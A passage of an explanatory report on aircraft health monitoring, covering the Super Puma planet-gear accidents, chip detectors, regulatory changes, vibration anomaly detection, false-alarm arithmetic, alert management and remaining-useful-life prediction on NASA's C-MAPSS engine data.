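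Nobody knows for how much of the 260 hours the damage could realistically have been detected. The Board cites a laboratory test on a different type of steel in which the slow early stage took up 80% of the life and growth then accelerated. If the same proportion applied to this gear, the fast stage would have lasted at most 52 hours, about the time between two routine checks. Because the steels differ, this only illustrates how much shorter the useful interval could have been.

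### A missed signal and a missing one

In 1980, a Puma, an older helicopter with a similar gearbox, crashed in Brunei after a planet gear broke up, killing all 12 people on board. For six weeks beforehand, mechanics had been finding large amounts of metal on the magnetic plug and filter. They thought the amount was acceptable because they had misunderstood an unfamiliar metric term in the manual.

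In Brunei, people misread a strong signal. On LN-OJF there was no signal the equipment could detect. G-REDL had elements of both, because engineers misidentified the only particle they found and the detectors then caught nothing more. People can also recognise damage but misjudge how much it matters, as happened with an engine mount on the MD-11.

Clear units, pictures of particles and written records of telephone calls can help people interpret a signal. They would have made no difference on LN-OJF, because the mechanics had no particle to interpret. A failure that produces no usable signal requires a different measurement or design.

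Most of the action after G-REDL addressed the missed signal. Regulators ordered the magnets removed, and the manufacturer added colour pictures to its guide to particles. Jarvis and Sleight made 17 recommendations, some of which went beyond the missed signal. They asked the manufacturer to introduce another way to detect damage, such as analysing debris in the oil, and to examine critical parts that workshops had rejected. They also asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to re-evaluate the gearbox against the current fatigue requirements.

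In reply to the first of these, Airbus Helicopters said that magnetic plugs and chip detectors were sufficient for safety. It had withdrawn its support for routine oil analysis in 1986, arguing that waiting for the conventional warnings never endangered an aircraft. Its new fatigue calculations confirmed an unlimited life for the gear, but they did not cover rolling contact fatigue, which later started the crack in LN-OJF. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway, the company attributed the G-REDL accident mainly to a maintenance error.

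Enough was known at the time to show that the warning interval might be much shorter than the designers had assumed, even though nobody knew how the crack in G-REDL's gear had started. In July 2009 the manufacturer told operators that a fatigue crack sheds few particles and grows faster than surface damage. Jarvis and Sleight noted that the damage did not fit ordinary spalling and described how a crack starting at a defect inside the gear could remain undetectable until it reached the surface. Airbus Helicopters, the manufacturer, and EASA say that nothing known at the time pointed to a crack that could grow below the surface with so little spalling. They have a fair point about the exact mechanism, because investigators never recovered the part of the gear where the crack began.

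Rejected gears could have provided better evidence. After G-REDL, the manufacturer found cracks beneath the flaking on two planet gears from other helicopters, one of which a workshop had removed in 2005. But as far as the Norwegian investigators could establish, the manufacturer did not look for more cracks by cutting open any of the second-stage planet gears scrapped between the two accidents.

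### What changed in the rules

When regulators certified the EC 225 LP in 2004, gearboxes had to have chip detectors, but manufacturers did not have to show what share of the debris the detectors would catch. According to the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, EASA now requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their detectors can capture metal in the sizes and concentrations that could occur in service, and to consider whether anything in the gearbox could keep debris from reaching a detector. These requirements could have revealed both the ring of magnets and the 12% capture rate.

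EASA also changed its fatigue guidance and now advises manufacturers to explicitly consider fatigue from rolling contact, including pits and flaking that can lead to cracks.

Since 1989, the rules had required designers to account for flaws in fatigue-critical parts, but regulators let the manufacturer of the EC 225 LP use the older rule for its planet gears because their design had not changed since the AS332 L2. Each gear carried 12 to 14% more load in the new helicopter, so the manufacturer lowered the operating limit from 6,600 to 4,400 hours.

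The FAA treats this exemption as one of the main lessons of the accident, but it may not have been decisive, because a damage tolerance analysis covers only the kinds of damage its authors think to include. Airbus Helicopters and EASA told the Norwegian investigators that the newer rule would not have led to significant changes, because they did not then regard spalling as a threat to the gear's strength.

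For the existing helicopters, regulators required a new magnetic plug that raised the capture rate for metal particles from 12% to 50%. Operators also had to inspect the detectors more often and remove gears with bearings from one of the two suppliers. Both broken gears had come from that supplier, whose design put more stress on the bearing track. Regulators set a mandatory life limit for the remaining gears and later cut it to 1,100 hours.

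The new plug has a 50% chance of capturing each particle, which raises the chance of catching at least one of three from 32% to 88%. If the gear sheds only one particle in time, the chance is 50%, and if it sheds none, the plug cannot detect the damage. Someone also has to identify a captured particle correctly, which people had failed to do in both Brunei and Aberdeen.

### Designing a part to survive damage

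The Accident Investigation Board Norway concludes that better monitoring should be only a temporary measure for these gearboxes. It doubts that anyone can design a warning system that is sensitive enough and leaves enough time to act. It therefore recommends a rule that the failure of a part inside the main gearbox must not cause a catastrophe. If one part breaks, others should carry the load until someone detects the damage.

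The argument is especially strong for gears because they go through many load cycles. An aircraft fuselage takes one large pressure load per flight. A Super Puma's rotor turns 265 times a minute, or nearly 16,000 times an hour, and its planet gears take load on every turn. Even if a crack grows only slightly with each load, the interval between detectable and critical damage can be short in flight hours. Mechanics would also have to take the gearbox apart to look for the crack directly, which could introduce a new fault each time.

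Airbus Helicopters has a statistical case for keeping the existing design with better protection. In 2017 it estimated that a planet gear would fail undetected 4.3 times per billion flight hours. That estimate included experience from the older AS332 L1, which has nine smaller planet gears in the last stage instead of eight. The Board argues that the older design tends to give earlier warning, because the inner track of its bearings is more likely to flake first. Using only the two models with the newer gears would raise the estimate to 28 per billion. Both figures meet the "extremely remote" standard of the 1980 rule, but at certification the manufacturer had claimed a rate below one per billion for the AS332 L2. All these estimates also depend on knowing how the gears fail, which the original analysis got wrong.

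The evidence shows that none of the monitors fitted to the two helicopters could reliably protect such a gear, but future monitors may do better. Researchers at Cranfield University have shown that sensors inside a gearbox can detect damage more effectively than those on the outside, although their equipment was not ready for use in flight. The Board recommends more research on detection.

Redesigning gearboxes also has drawbacks. In response to the Norwegian recommendations, EASA sponsored a study of gearbox designs, which the FAA summarises. It found that gearboxes with planet gears were more vulnerable than the collector type, which had no known catastrophic failures. It also proposed features that stop cracks at the joint between parts, prevent broken pieces from jamming the gears or provide a second path for the load. These changes would involve compromises in weight and reliability,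 and some would be hard to reconcile with current certification standards.

A structure with two load paths still needs inspection. If one path breaks and nobody notices, the helicopter depends entirely on the other. The warning interval then runs from the first break to the second, and mechanics have to find the damage within it. But they can look for a broken part instead of a few flakes of metal, and the designer can make the remaining path strong enough to give them time.

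## Turning sensor data into alerts

A flake of steel on a chip detector is direct evidence of wear, but most aircraft sensors measure temperatures, pressures, speeds and vibration, which usually change far more with the weather and the thrust setting than with damage. Engineers therefore use the readings to calculate a condition indicator, a number that should change as a part degrades. When the indicator crosses a limit, the software issues an alert that someone should act.

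### Comparing an engine with a healthy one

Airlines' ground software usually corrects an engine's readings for flight conditions, then subtracts the values that a model of the fleet's average engine gives at the same operating point (Simon, *An Integrated Architecture for On-Board Aircraft Engine Performance Trend Monitoring*, 2010).

Suppose the model predicts an exhaust temperature of 850 °C and the engine runs at 862 °C. The 12 °C difference is weak evidence of a fault by itself, because no two engines are built exactly alike and they wear at different rates. The software also compares the difference with those from the engine's recent flights. For example, a difference that was 11 °C last month and is 19 °C now has grown by 8 °C. Ordinary wear builds up slowly, so a sudden shift may indicate a fault. It may also be harmless, since washing the compressor shifts the readings too.

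A limit based on the engine's own history can be much tighter than one based on the fleet. If healthy engines run from 20 °C below the fleet average to 25 °C above it, a fleet-based limit has to be more than 25 °C above average, and an 8 °C shift in one engine would usually go unnoticed.

Airlines also track slow wear, mainly through the exhaust temperature margin. This is the gap between the maximum permitted exhaust temperature and the temperature the engine reaches at full take-off thrust. As blades erode and seals leak, the engine burns more fuel for the same thrust and runs hotter, so the margin shrinks. When the margin is gone, the engine can no longer deliver full thrust on a hot day without exceeding the temperature limit.

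### Finding the worn module

Before taking an engine off the wing, an airline would like to know whether the compressor, the turbine or another module has degraded. No sensor measures a module's efficiency directly, so engineers infer it from the readings with an equation:

Δy = HΔh + v

Here Δy is the list of differences between measured and expected readings. Δh is the list of unknown changes in each module's efficiency and the amount of air it can pass. The matrix H, which engineers derive from a physical model of the engine, gives the effect of each change on each reading, and v is measurement noise.

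For example, suppose a 1% loss of compressor efficiency raises the exhaust temperature by 8 °C and the compressor outlet temperature by 5 °C, while a 1% loss of turbine efficiency raises the exhaust temperature by 10 °C and doesn't change the outlet temperature. If the exhaust is 18 °C too hot and the outlet is 5 °C too hot, each module has lost 1% of its efficiency. With the exhaust reading alone, the cause could be a 1.8% loss in the turbine, a 2.25% loss in the compressor, or any combination of losses that adds up to 18 °C.

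Real engines usually provide fewer readings than there are unknowns. An engine with five modules has ten unknowns, but Simon puts the usual number of suitable sensors at four to eight. Many explanations therefore fit the data equally well, and the software has to favour some of them, such as those that match typical wear.

When readings shift suddenly, most methods assume a single fault and compare the readings with the pattern each possible fault would produce. The result is often a ranked list of possible causes.

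### Isolating one gear

Dozens of gears vibrate at once in a helicopter's gearbox, and one sensor may have to monitor several of them. To isolate one gear's vibration, the software cuts the recording into pieces that each last exactly one turn of that gear's shaft, then averages the pieces. Vibration that repeats on every turn remains, while vibration from parts turning at other speeds tends to cancel out. Averaging 400 turns reduces random vibration by a factor of 20, the square root of 400.

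The average still contains a strong, regular tone from the teeth meshing, with 40 pulses per turn for a gear with 40 teeth. Removing that tone makes it easier to see whether one tooth behaves differently from the rest. The software then calculates several condition indicators. One is the strength of the once-per-turn vibration, which rises if a shaft is out of balance. Another is the spikiness of the signal left after removing the tone, which may rise if a tooth cracks.

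This method suits gears better than bearings. A bearing's rollers slip slightly, so their vibration does not repeat exactly with each turn of the shaft, and the averaging removes much of it. In both Super Puma accidents, the damage involved a bearing track.

### Setting the limit

The simplest alert limit is the fleet's average plus three standard deviations. If healthy readings followed a bell curve, about 1 in 740 would exceed it. Helicopter vibration does not follow a bell curve, and gearboxes of the same type differ a lot. Some systems therefore set a separate limit for each gearbox using data from its first flights after installation. But if mechanics install a gearbox that already has a defect, the software will treat the defect as normal.

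In 2002, mechanics removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma after a chip warning and found a large crack in the bevel pinion, a gear that redirects power towards the rotor. This kind of crack normally sheds no metal, and the warning came only because a second crack happened to release a fragment. Several vibration indicators had been drifting, but no single drift was abnormal for the fleet, and the monitoring system had issued no alert.

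The near miss led Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to pay GE Aviation for a better method, which GE developed with the operator Bristow Helicopters. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) covers the five years of work.

### Learning what is normal

One way to apply machine learning is to train a model on examples of healthy and damaged parts. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter HUMS Data* (Azzam and Harrison, 1999), from an earlier CAA project, describes a test of this approach on gearbox oil samples. The researchers trained a neural network and a regression model on 67 samples, only nine of them from damaged bearings. The models classified most of the remaining samples correctly and could have detected one bearing fault 170 hours before the magnetic plug did. But the training and test samples for each kind of damage apparently came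 from the same faulty gearbox, so the test is weak evidence that the models would work on other gearboxes. The CAA concluded that a shortage of failures would probably always limit this approach, whereas data from healthy machines were plentiful.

GE's method therefore needs no examples of failure. It treats eight indicators from one gear as the coordinates of a point. Over many flights, the points form clusters, which GE describes with a sum of bell-shaped distributions:

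p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x)

Each N is one distribution over all eight indicators, and each w is its weight. The total, p(x), is high where past readings are common and low where they are rare. A new reading with a very low p(x) is an anomaly, even if all eight indicators are within their own limits. Similarly, a height of 1.9 metres and a weight of 50 kilograms are each unremarkable in an adult, but the combination is rare.

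The past readings inevitably include some undetected faults, which a simple version of the model would learn as normal. GE's software therefore removes the clusters that are least representative of gearboxes in general, though a fault that is common enough will still pass as normal. An engineer sets the share of data to discard. This is usually 1 or 2%, but GE used 8% because faulty sensors had contaminated so much of the helicopter data.

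GE built separate models for unusual values and unusual changes, which correspond to the two comparisons airlines make for engines. When GE ran the models on the 2002 data, they flagged the cracked pinion about 40 flight hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single crack that the developers already knew about.

### Faulty clocks and 166 spellings

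In *Lessons Learned from Aircraft Component Failure Prediction using Full Flight Sensor Data* (2023), Boeing data scientists Wang, Puigh and colleagues described the obstacles they met in building alerts for airlines. A modern aircraft records thousands of quantities about once a second, but for a typical component the team had only a few hundred histories, few of which ended in failure.

Timestamps were another source of errors. In one set of recordings, the aircraft stored the date once a minute and the time of day once a second. For part of the minute after midnight, software that filled the gaps by reusing the last recorded date would combine the new time with the old date, so the flight seemed to jump back almost 24 hours. Some such faults occur in only a few flights, so the team recommends checking every flight rather than a sample.

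The maintenance records were worse. One component could occupy four positions (L1, L2, R1 and R2), but mechanics had typed the position as free text, and the team found 166 versions. If an analyst misreads the position, one valve's failure is matched to the sensor history of a healthy valve.

A removal also doesn't always mean a failure. Mechanics remove parts for upgrades, cleaning or scheduled replacement, or to use them on another aircraft. Sometimes the workshop tests a removed part and finds nothing wrong, which the industry calls "no fault found". Wang and colleagues suggest that analysts may exclude these parts from the failures. That is often right, because the fault may have been in the wiring, but some parts fail only in the cold or vibration of flight and pass every bench test. If 10 of the 30 "failures" in a training set were healthy parts, the model would be trained on wrong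 labels for a third of its failure examples.

The team reduced each flight to a few summary numbers, chosen with engineers' help, and applied fairly simple machine learning to the sequence of flights. Most of the engineers' first ideas worked on sample flights but failed on the full data. The finished models typically estimated after each flight whether a part would fail within 30 days, and the estimate could switch between yes and no from one flight to the next.

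Later work has eased some of these problems. *Transforming repetitive defect detection at TUI Airline with Artificial Intelligence* (Kropp and Graesch, 2025) describes a tool that uses a large language model to translate logbook entries into English. The tool also corrects the codes for aircraft systems and gives each part a single name, so that "coffee maker" and "espresso machine" count as the same part. At the time, it could not yet extract a part's location, the field where Boeing found 166 versions. Kropp and Graesch give no error rates.

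In *An Industrial PHM Framework Aimed at Condition-Based Maintenance and Fleet Management*, Baldo (2026) combined sensor files, equipment registers and maintenance logs from a fleet of jet trainers. Baldo still finds that most machine-learning studies assume clean data and that few of their methods are used on real fleets. Models can now process much longer sequences than the few thousand time steps that limited Boeing's team in 2023, but longer sequences do not give them more failures to learn from.

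### Why most flagged flights are false alarms

The rarity of failures also causes problems once a model is in use. Suppose a part is about to fail on 1 flight in 10,000, and a model flags 90% of those flights (its sensitivity) and 1% of all other flights (its false-alarm rate).

In a million flights, 100 come from failing parts, and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy flights. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged flights, or 0.9%, are true warnings. In general:

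share of flags that are true = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of flights that come from failing parts, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is this small, better sensitivity barely helps. Raising it to 100% brings the share of true flags to 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% brings it to 8%.

This problem may not show up in test results. *Aircraft Engine Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Borguet and colleagues, 2013) presents a NASA benchmark that simulates about 10,000 engines and sets a target of at most one false alarm per 1,000 flights. It scores methods on roughly 268,000 healthy flights and 62,000 faulty ones. If a model met the target with 90% sensitivity, 99.5% of its alerts would be true on the benchmark, but only 8% would be true in the fleet above. The benchmark is still a fair way to compare methods, because sensitivity and false-alarm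 rate do not depend on how common faults are, but an airline has to work out the share of true alerts for its own fleet.

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth having. If a check costs $500 and catching a failure saves $50,000, the airline breaks even when 1 alert in 100 is true. This assumes that the check finds the damage and that mechanics do not cause new damage during it.

### Combining flights into one alert

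GE's software issued an alert only if at least three of the last four readings were anomalous. If this rule is applied to the example, with one reading per flight and independent false flags, a healthy part has about a 4 in a million chance of triggering an alert in any four flights, while a failing part has a 95% chance. If 1 in 10,000 sets of four flights comes from a failing part, 96% of alerts are now true.

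The gain from combining flights depends on false flags being independent from one flight to the next, as it did for repeated crack inspections. A loose connector can distort the readings on every flight until someone fixes it. If one false flag in ten comes from a lasting fault of this kind, the share of true alerts drops from 96% to about 9%. If all of them do, it drops to 0.9%, which is no improvement over using a single flight.

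Combining flights also delays alerts. The rule needs at least three flights, so it cannot help with damage that becomes critical in two. It also works poorly for faint signals. If the model flags a failing part on only half its flights, the chance of an alert in any given four flights is 31%.

Wang and colleagues argue that airlines should evaluate a model alert by alert rather than flight by flight. They would count the failures it caught, the failures that came without an alert, and those that happened after an inspection had found nothing. A valve that the model flags on 30 flights before it fails counts as 30 successes when scored by flight, but the airline has avoided at most one breakdown.

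### The trial on North Sea helicopters

GE and Bristow tested the learned models on Bristow's European fleet of AS332L Super Pumas, which numbered 15 when the project began. Every night, Bristow's computers sent the vibration data from Aberdeen to GE in Southampton. The existing monitoring system ran on the same helicopters, so the two sets of alerts can be compared directly. GE rebuilt its models between the two periods.

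| | June to November 2006 | January to December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the learned models | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Flying hours per learned-model alert | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Alerts from the learned models with a stricter limit | not calculated | 587 |

In 2008, the learned models produced 14% fewer alerts per flying hour than the existing system. But the existing system's count includes alerts that a new filter could have hidden from Bristow's engineers, so the real difference may have been smaller. One alert every seven hours is still a lot to review. In the second period, GE's analysts reviewed the results daily and told Bristow which ones to follow up.

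Raising the alert limit on GE's "probability of anomaly" score from 0.90 to 0.98 would have cut the alerts by more than 60%. The score expresses how unusual a reading is, not how likely the gear is to be damaged. With the stricter limit, 14 of the 15 cases that GE documented from the later stage of the project would still have triggered an alert. GE had picked those cases as examples, so they cannot show how many real faults the limit would miss.

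GE documented 30 cases. In seven, the learned models flagged a problem that the existing system had missed. Five of these were faults in the monitoring equipment, and two were possible gearbox faults. Both systems raised alerts in 13 cases, and the learned models' alerts were often earlier or clearer. The learned models missed one case of damaged tail rotor bearings that the existing system caught, and GE then added a model for the shafts concerned. Three cases involved false or premature alerts, and six had no known cause. In one of those six, a gear's meshing tone was abnormally weak after monitoring began and returned to normal over about a month.

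The trial's biggest weakness is that nobody confirmed the gearbox faults. Bristow asked the manufacturer for workshop reports on the gearboxes it had rejected and received none during either period. GE therefore counted an alert as correct if the operator decided maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal after the work, but a replacement gearbox will often give normal readings whether or not the old one was damaged.

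The CAA judged the system effective and practical and recommended a plan to introduce it across Britain's offshore helicopter fleets. The trial supports that judgment for finding unusual data and broken sensors. The evidence that the models can find a dangerous crack in time still comes mainly from the bevel pinion from 2002. GE later analysed the data from G-REDL, the Super Puma lost in 2009, and found no sign of the damage.

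### What airlines and vendors report

Companies that sell these systems report large benefits. Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* promises fewer delays, lower costs and less unscheduled maintenance. *Predictive Maintenance for Aerospace*, an article by the software vendor iFactory, says the Brazilian airline Azul prevented 150 events a month and gained $6 million a week. It also says GE Aerospace detected problems 60% earlier, raised detection rates by 45% and halved false alerts.

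These claims are weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because companies made them about their own products or operations and a vendor with an interest in the subject passed them on. Azul's figures work out at about $170,000 per event. The airline cannot observe the breakdowns it avoided, so its total depends on how it decides which alerts would otherwise have led to one. Rolls-Royce's estimate for 2008 has the same problem.

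Percentages can be even harder to interpret. iFactory's *Predictive Maintenance in Aerospace* reports that Delta Air Lines achieves "99% engine removal prediction accuracy". If 1% of engines need removal in a given month, a program that always predicts "no removal" is also 99% accurate. If the figure means that 99% of the predicted removals were necessary, it is impressive, but it doesn't count the removals that Delta failed to predict.

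An airline could convincingly test whether alerts reduce delays by withholding alerts about failures that pose no danger from a random part of its fleet, then comparing delays with the rest of the fleet. It could also count how many flagged parts failed after it left them in place for lack of a spare. Comparing delays before and after an airline buys a system is less reliable, because manufacturers also redesign troublesome parts and airlines change their fleets and schedules.

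### When mechanics stop believing alerts

A false alert wastes an inspection, and repeated false alerts can lead mechanics to ignore true ones. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Boeing has adjusted the logic and frequency of its alerts to reduce clutter for airlines.

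In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice wrote in 2025 that companies often measure how well alerts perform too early or not at all. They discuss managing a catalogue of thousands of alerts, and warn that never retiring old ones leads to "operator fatigue and distrust".

The main example is a valve that controls cooling air on the Boeing 737 MAX. A seal inside it tended to tear, and warnings about the valve became a leading cause of disrupted schedules. Boeing built an alert that detected the tear as it began, using data that took a day or two to arrive, and later built a real-time version. The supplier then redesigned the valve, which made the alerts obsolete wherever airlines had fitted the new one. Boeing is switching them off for airlines that report the change, but replacing so many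 valves has taken years. Airlines now want an alert for the new valve, but it is less clear how that valve fails. Boeing expects the new alert to depend on motor current measurements that the aircraft does not yet record.

To manage so many alerts, Sindewald and colleagues suggest first ranking them by how often airlines act on them, then checking the accuracy of the lowest-ranked ones in detail. This saves a lot of work, but the ranking measures mechanics' trust in an alert rather than its accuracy. Mechanics who trusted a bad alert could keep replacing sound valves for years, and the alert's high ranking would exempt it from the detailed check. Workshop reports on the removed valves would reveal the mistake, if they reached the engineers who maintain the alerts.

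## Predicting how long a part will last

An alert is more useful if the airline also knows how soon the part is likely to fail. Remaining useful life is the predicted number of flights or hours before a part fails or reaches a set limit. Nobody knows the exact number in advance, because sensor readings show the damage only imperfectly and the part's future workload is uncertain. A complete prediction is therefore a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the part will fail within any given number of flights.

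A single estimate of a part's remaining life can be badly misleading because it omits the uncertainty. Suppose two bearings each have an expected remaining life of 100 flights, normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 flights for the first and 40 for the second. The chance of failure within the next 50 flights is less than one in a million for the first bearing and about 11% for the second. An airline given only the expected life would treat them alike.

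### Three ways to estimate remaining life

Engineers can calculate remaining life from the physics of damage. For metal fatigue, they test samples at different stresses and record how many load cycles each one survives, which gives the S-N curve. Miner's rule then adds up the share of the part's life that each kind of flight has used:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n is the number of flights of one kind so far, and N is the number that would use up the part's whole life. The part fails when D reaches 1. Suppose a point on a wing would last for 40,000 calm flights or 10,000 rough ones. After 12,000 calm flights and 4,000 rough ones, D is 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.7. The remaining 0.3 would cover 12,000 more calm flights or 3,000 more rough ones, so the remaining life depends on where the airline sends the aircraft.

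This calculation is laborious because engineers must simulate the airflow and stresses for every segment of a flight. In *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to reproduce its results for 38 wing locations on a tactical aircraft. A single network learned poorly, so they split the task into predicting stress, damage and life, which also lets engineers check each step. The networks learned from conventional calculations, so their accuracy does not show that real wings crack when predicted. The predicted life ends at the first detectable crack, which is a potential failure rather than a functional one.

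A statistical model estimates when a measured signal will reach a limit. Suppose an engine has 20 °C of exhaust temperature margin left and loses an average of 0.02 °C per flight. It should reach the limit in about 1,000 flights. If the margin also changes at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C per flight, the average time to the limit is still about 1,000 flights, but one engine in ten reaches it within about 640. Uncertainty about the rate of loss would widen the spread of predicted lifetimes further.

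Some methods combine physics and statistics. *Modeling Propagation of Gas Path Damage*, a NASA paper, describes one that uses an engine simulation to find the loss of efficiency and airflow that best explains the sensor readings, then tracks how fast that loss is growing.

The third option is a neural network trained on histories that end in failure. Each training example might contain the sensor readings from 40 consecutive flights and how many flights the engine had left after that. The network can combine many signals without a damage formula or a known limit for any of them.

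A physical model can give an estimate before any part has failed, but it covers only the kinds of damage its designers included, which was the problem with the Super Puma's gears. A statistical model works well for gradual wear but poorly for sudden damage. A neural network is the most flexible of the three, but it depends most on recorded failures, which are scarce.

### NASA's simulated engines

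Manufacturers and airlines rarely publish data on failures, so researchers often train and test these networks on simulated engines. NASA's C-MAPSS software (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) models a large turbofan engine. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues used it to generate the field's standard test data, described in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008).

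Each simulated engine starts with a random amount of wear. A fault then reduces a module's efficiency and airflow capacity at an exponential rate, and the software calculates how this changes the sensor readings. The published data contain 21 noisy sensor readings and three operating settings for each flight.

In the simulation, an engine fails when its health index reaches zero, without any part breaking. The index is the smallest of the engine's operating margins, which include the exhaust temperature margin. A crack in a turbine disc that left the airflow unchanged would not appear in the data.

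NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* has four subsets. The engine counts below come from *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014).

| Subset | Operating conditions | Kinds of fault | Engines for training | Engines for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
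| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 249 | 248 |

The training histories run until failure. The test histories stop earlier, and the model has to predict how many flights each engine had left.

Researchers usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. RMSE treats early and late predictions alike, although a late one can leave an engine in service until it fails. NASA therefore also uses an asymmetric score. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, the score for one engine is:

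exp(−d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (d < 0)

exp(d/10) − 1 if the prediction is late (d ≥ 0)

A perfect prediction scores zero. A prediction 10 flights early scores exp(10/13) − 1, or about 1.16, and one 10 flights late scores exp(1) − 1, or about 1.72. A subset's score is the sum over its test engines, and lower is better.

Large errors dominate the total score. A prediction 50 flights late scores about 147, as much as 86 predictions that are each 10 flights late. A prediction 10 flights late scores only one and a half times as much as one 10 flights early, whereas an engine failure can cost an airline many times more than an early removal. The score is a convention for comparing models and does not represent any airline's actual costs.

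### Results from 2026

The two most recent studies of the original data use networks designed for sequences. Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, trained four networks and another model to combine their predictions. Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, used a single, simpler network so it could run inside a flight simulator.

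| | FD001 | FD003 | FD004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, RMSE | 9.99 flights | 8.61 flights | not tested |
| Ürgen and Altınel, RMSE | 13.28 flights | not tested | 15.71 flights |

Ürgen and Altınel also report a NASA score of 320 on FD001, or 3.2 per engine. That total could come from predictions about 14 flights late on every engine, or from one prediction 58 flights late and 99 perfect ones, although an airline would see those as very different models.

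Hossain and colleagues present their result as an improvement on the best earlier figures, 11.12 and 11.02. But in their literature review they cite a simpler method with an error of 7.95 on FD003, which they leave out of their comparison table. Ramasso and Saxena had found similar problems in 2014. Of the 40 publications they reviewed, only 11 had used the full training and test sets, and they concluded that some published comparisons were invalid. More than half had used FD001, the easiest subset.

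Both 2026 studies also cap remaining life at 125 flights, so the networks learn to predict 125 for any engine with more than that left. The cap is sensible because sensor readings from a healthy engine contain little information about when a fault will begin. But it means the networks cannot distinguish an engine with 130 flights left from one with 300.

*Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more realistic successor, N-CMAPSS. The dataset takes altitude, speed and throttle settings from flights recorded aboard a commercial jet, and it makes the start of a fault depend on how hard the engine has worked. In one example, rapid degradation began after 19 flights in an engine that flew long routes and after 36 in one that flew short routes.

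*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) reports an error on this newer data of 11.51 flights across all kinds of fault, and 8.44 on engines in which several modules degrade together. Earlier studies it lists have errors from 5.64 to 12.5 flights, but they used different subsets, sensors and caps. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their cap lowers their reported error.

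### From simulated engines to an airline fleet

Every engine in the original data runs until it fails, after between 128 and 543 flights. Airline engines often run for thousands of flights between overhauls, and mechanics remove most parts while they still work. The record of such a removal, which statisticians call "censored", shows only that the part would have lasted longer than its time in service.

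Censored records can badly distort a prediction. In the earlier example of parts with a Weibull shape of 3, the average life is about 8,900 hours, but only 12% of the parts fail before mechanics replace the rest at 5,000 hours. An analyst who kept only those failures would estimate an average life of about 3,700 hours. Counting every removal as a failure would give about 4,850 hours, which mostly reflects the airline's replacement policy.

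Some statistical methods correctly treat each removal as a lower limit on the part's life. They could recover the true average here, but only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape after 5,000 hours, where the airline has no data. Tests on simulated engines that all run to failure do not check this assumption.

Maintenance also causes jumps in an engine's wear history. Washing the compressor restores some of the exhaust temperature margin, and after a workshop replaces one module, the engine contains parts of different ages. N-CMAPSS represents maintenance between flights only as random variation in the engine's condition and does not simulate washes or module replacements. A network trained on such data may treat a sudden improvement as noise when a repair has added thousands of flights to the engine's remaining life.

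Data preparation can hide a further difficulty. Henry and colleagues correct each engine's readings using the first fifth of its life, but nobody knows how long that will be while the engine is still in service. They acknowledge this and suggest using a fixed number of early flights instead, but did not measure how the change would affect their results.

So far, the evidence from real fleets is better for simpler predictions. In 2023, Boeing's team used airline data to estimate only whether a part would fail within 30 days. Henry and colleagues cite an earlier system that monitored an airline's CFM56 engines using rules written by experts, but it detected faults and did not predict remaining life.

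A convincing fleet test would record every prediction before anyone knew the outcome. If the model gave each of 200 parts a 10% chance of failing within 50 flights, about 20 should fail in that time. The airline would have to leave the parts in place, so it could only run this test on parts whose failure poses no danger.

### What a proof can establish

Testing a network on the histories of 100 engines shows how it performs on those histories. Formal verification proves mathematically that the network has a given property for every input within a specified range.

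Suppose a very small network predicts remaining life from a vibration reading v:

life = 100 − 5 × max(0, v − 10) + 3 × max(0, v − 12)

An engineer wants to prove that the prediction never falls below 76 flights when v is between 11 and 15. A verification tool first finds that max(0, v − 10) lies between 1 and 5 and that max(0, v − 12) lies between 0 and 3. Combining the worst case for each term gives a lower limit of 100 − 25 + 0, or 75, so the proof fails. But the two worst cases cannot occur together, because they need different values of v. The tool therefore splits the range at 13 and repeats the calculation. The lower limits are now 85 for the lower half and 78 for the upper half, both above 76, which proves the property. The best tools do this for networks with many thousands of such terms.

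The aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace has tried this on convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in a sequence of readings. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) describes a joint project on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. Collins also supplied three life-prediction networks to an annual contest for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe three kinds of property:

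- **Robustness:** the prediction stays within set limits when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the prediction moves in the expected direction when readings shift steadily by 5 to 20%. For example, worsening readings should not lengthen the predicted life.
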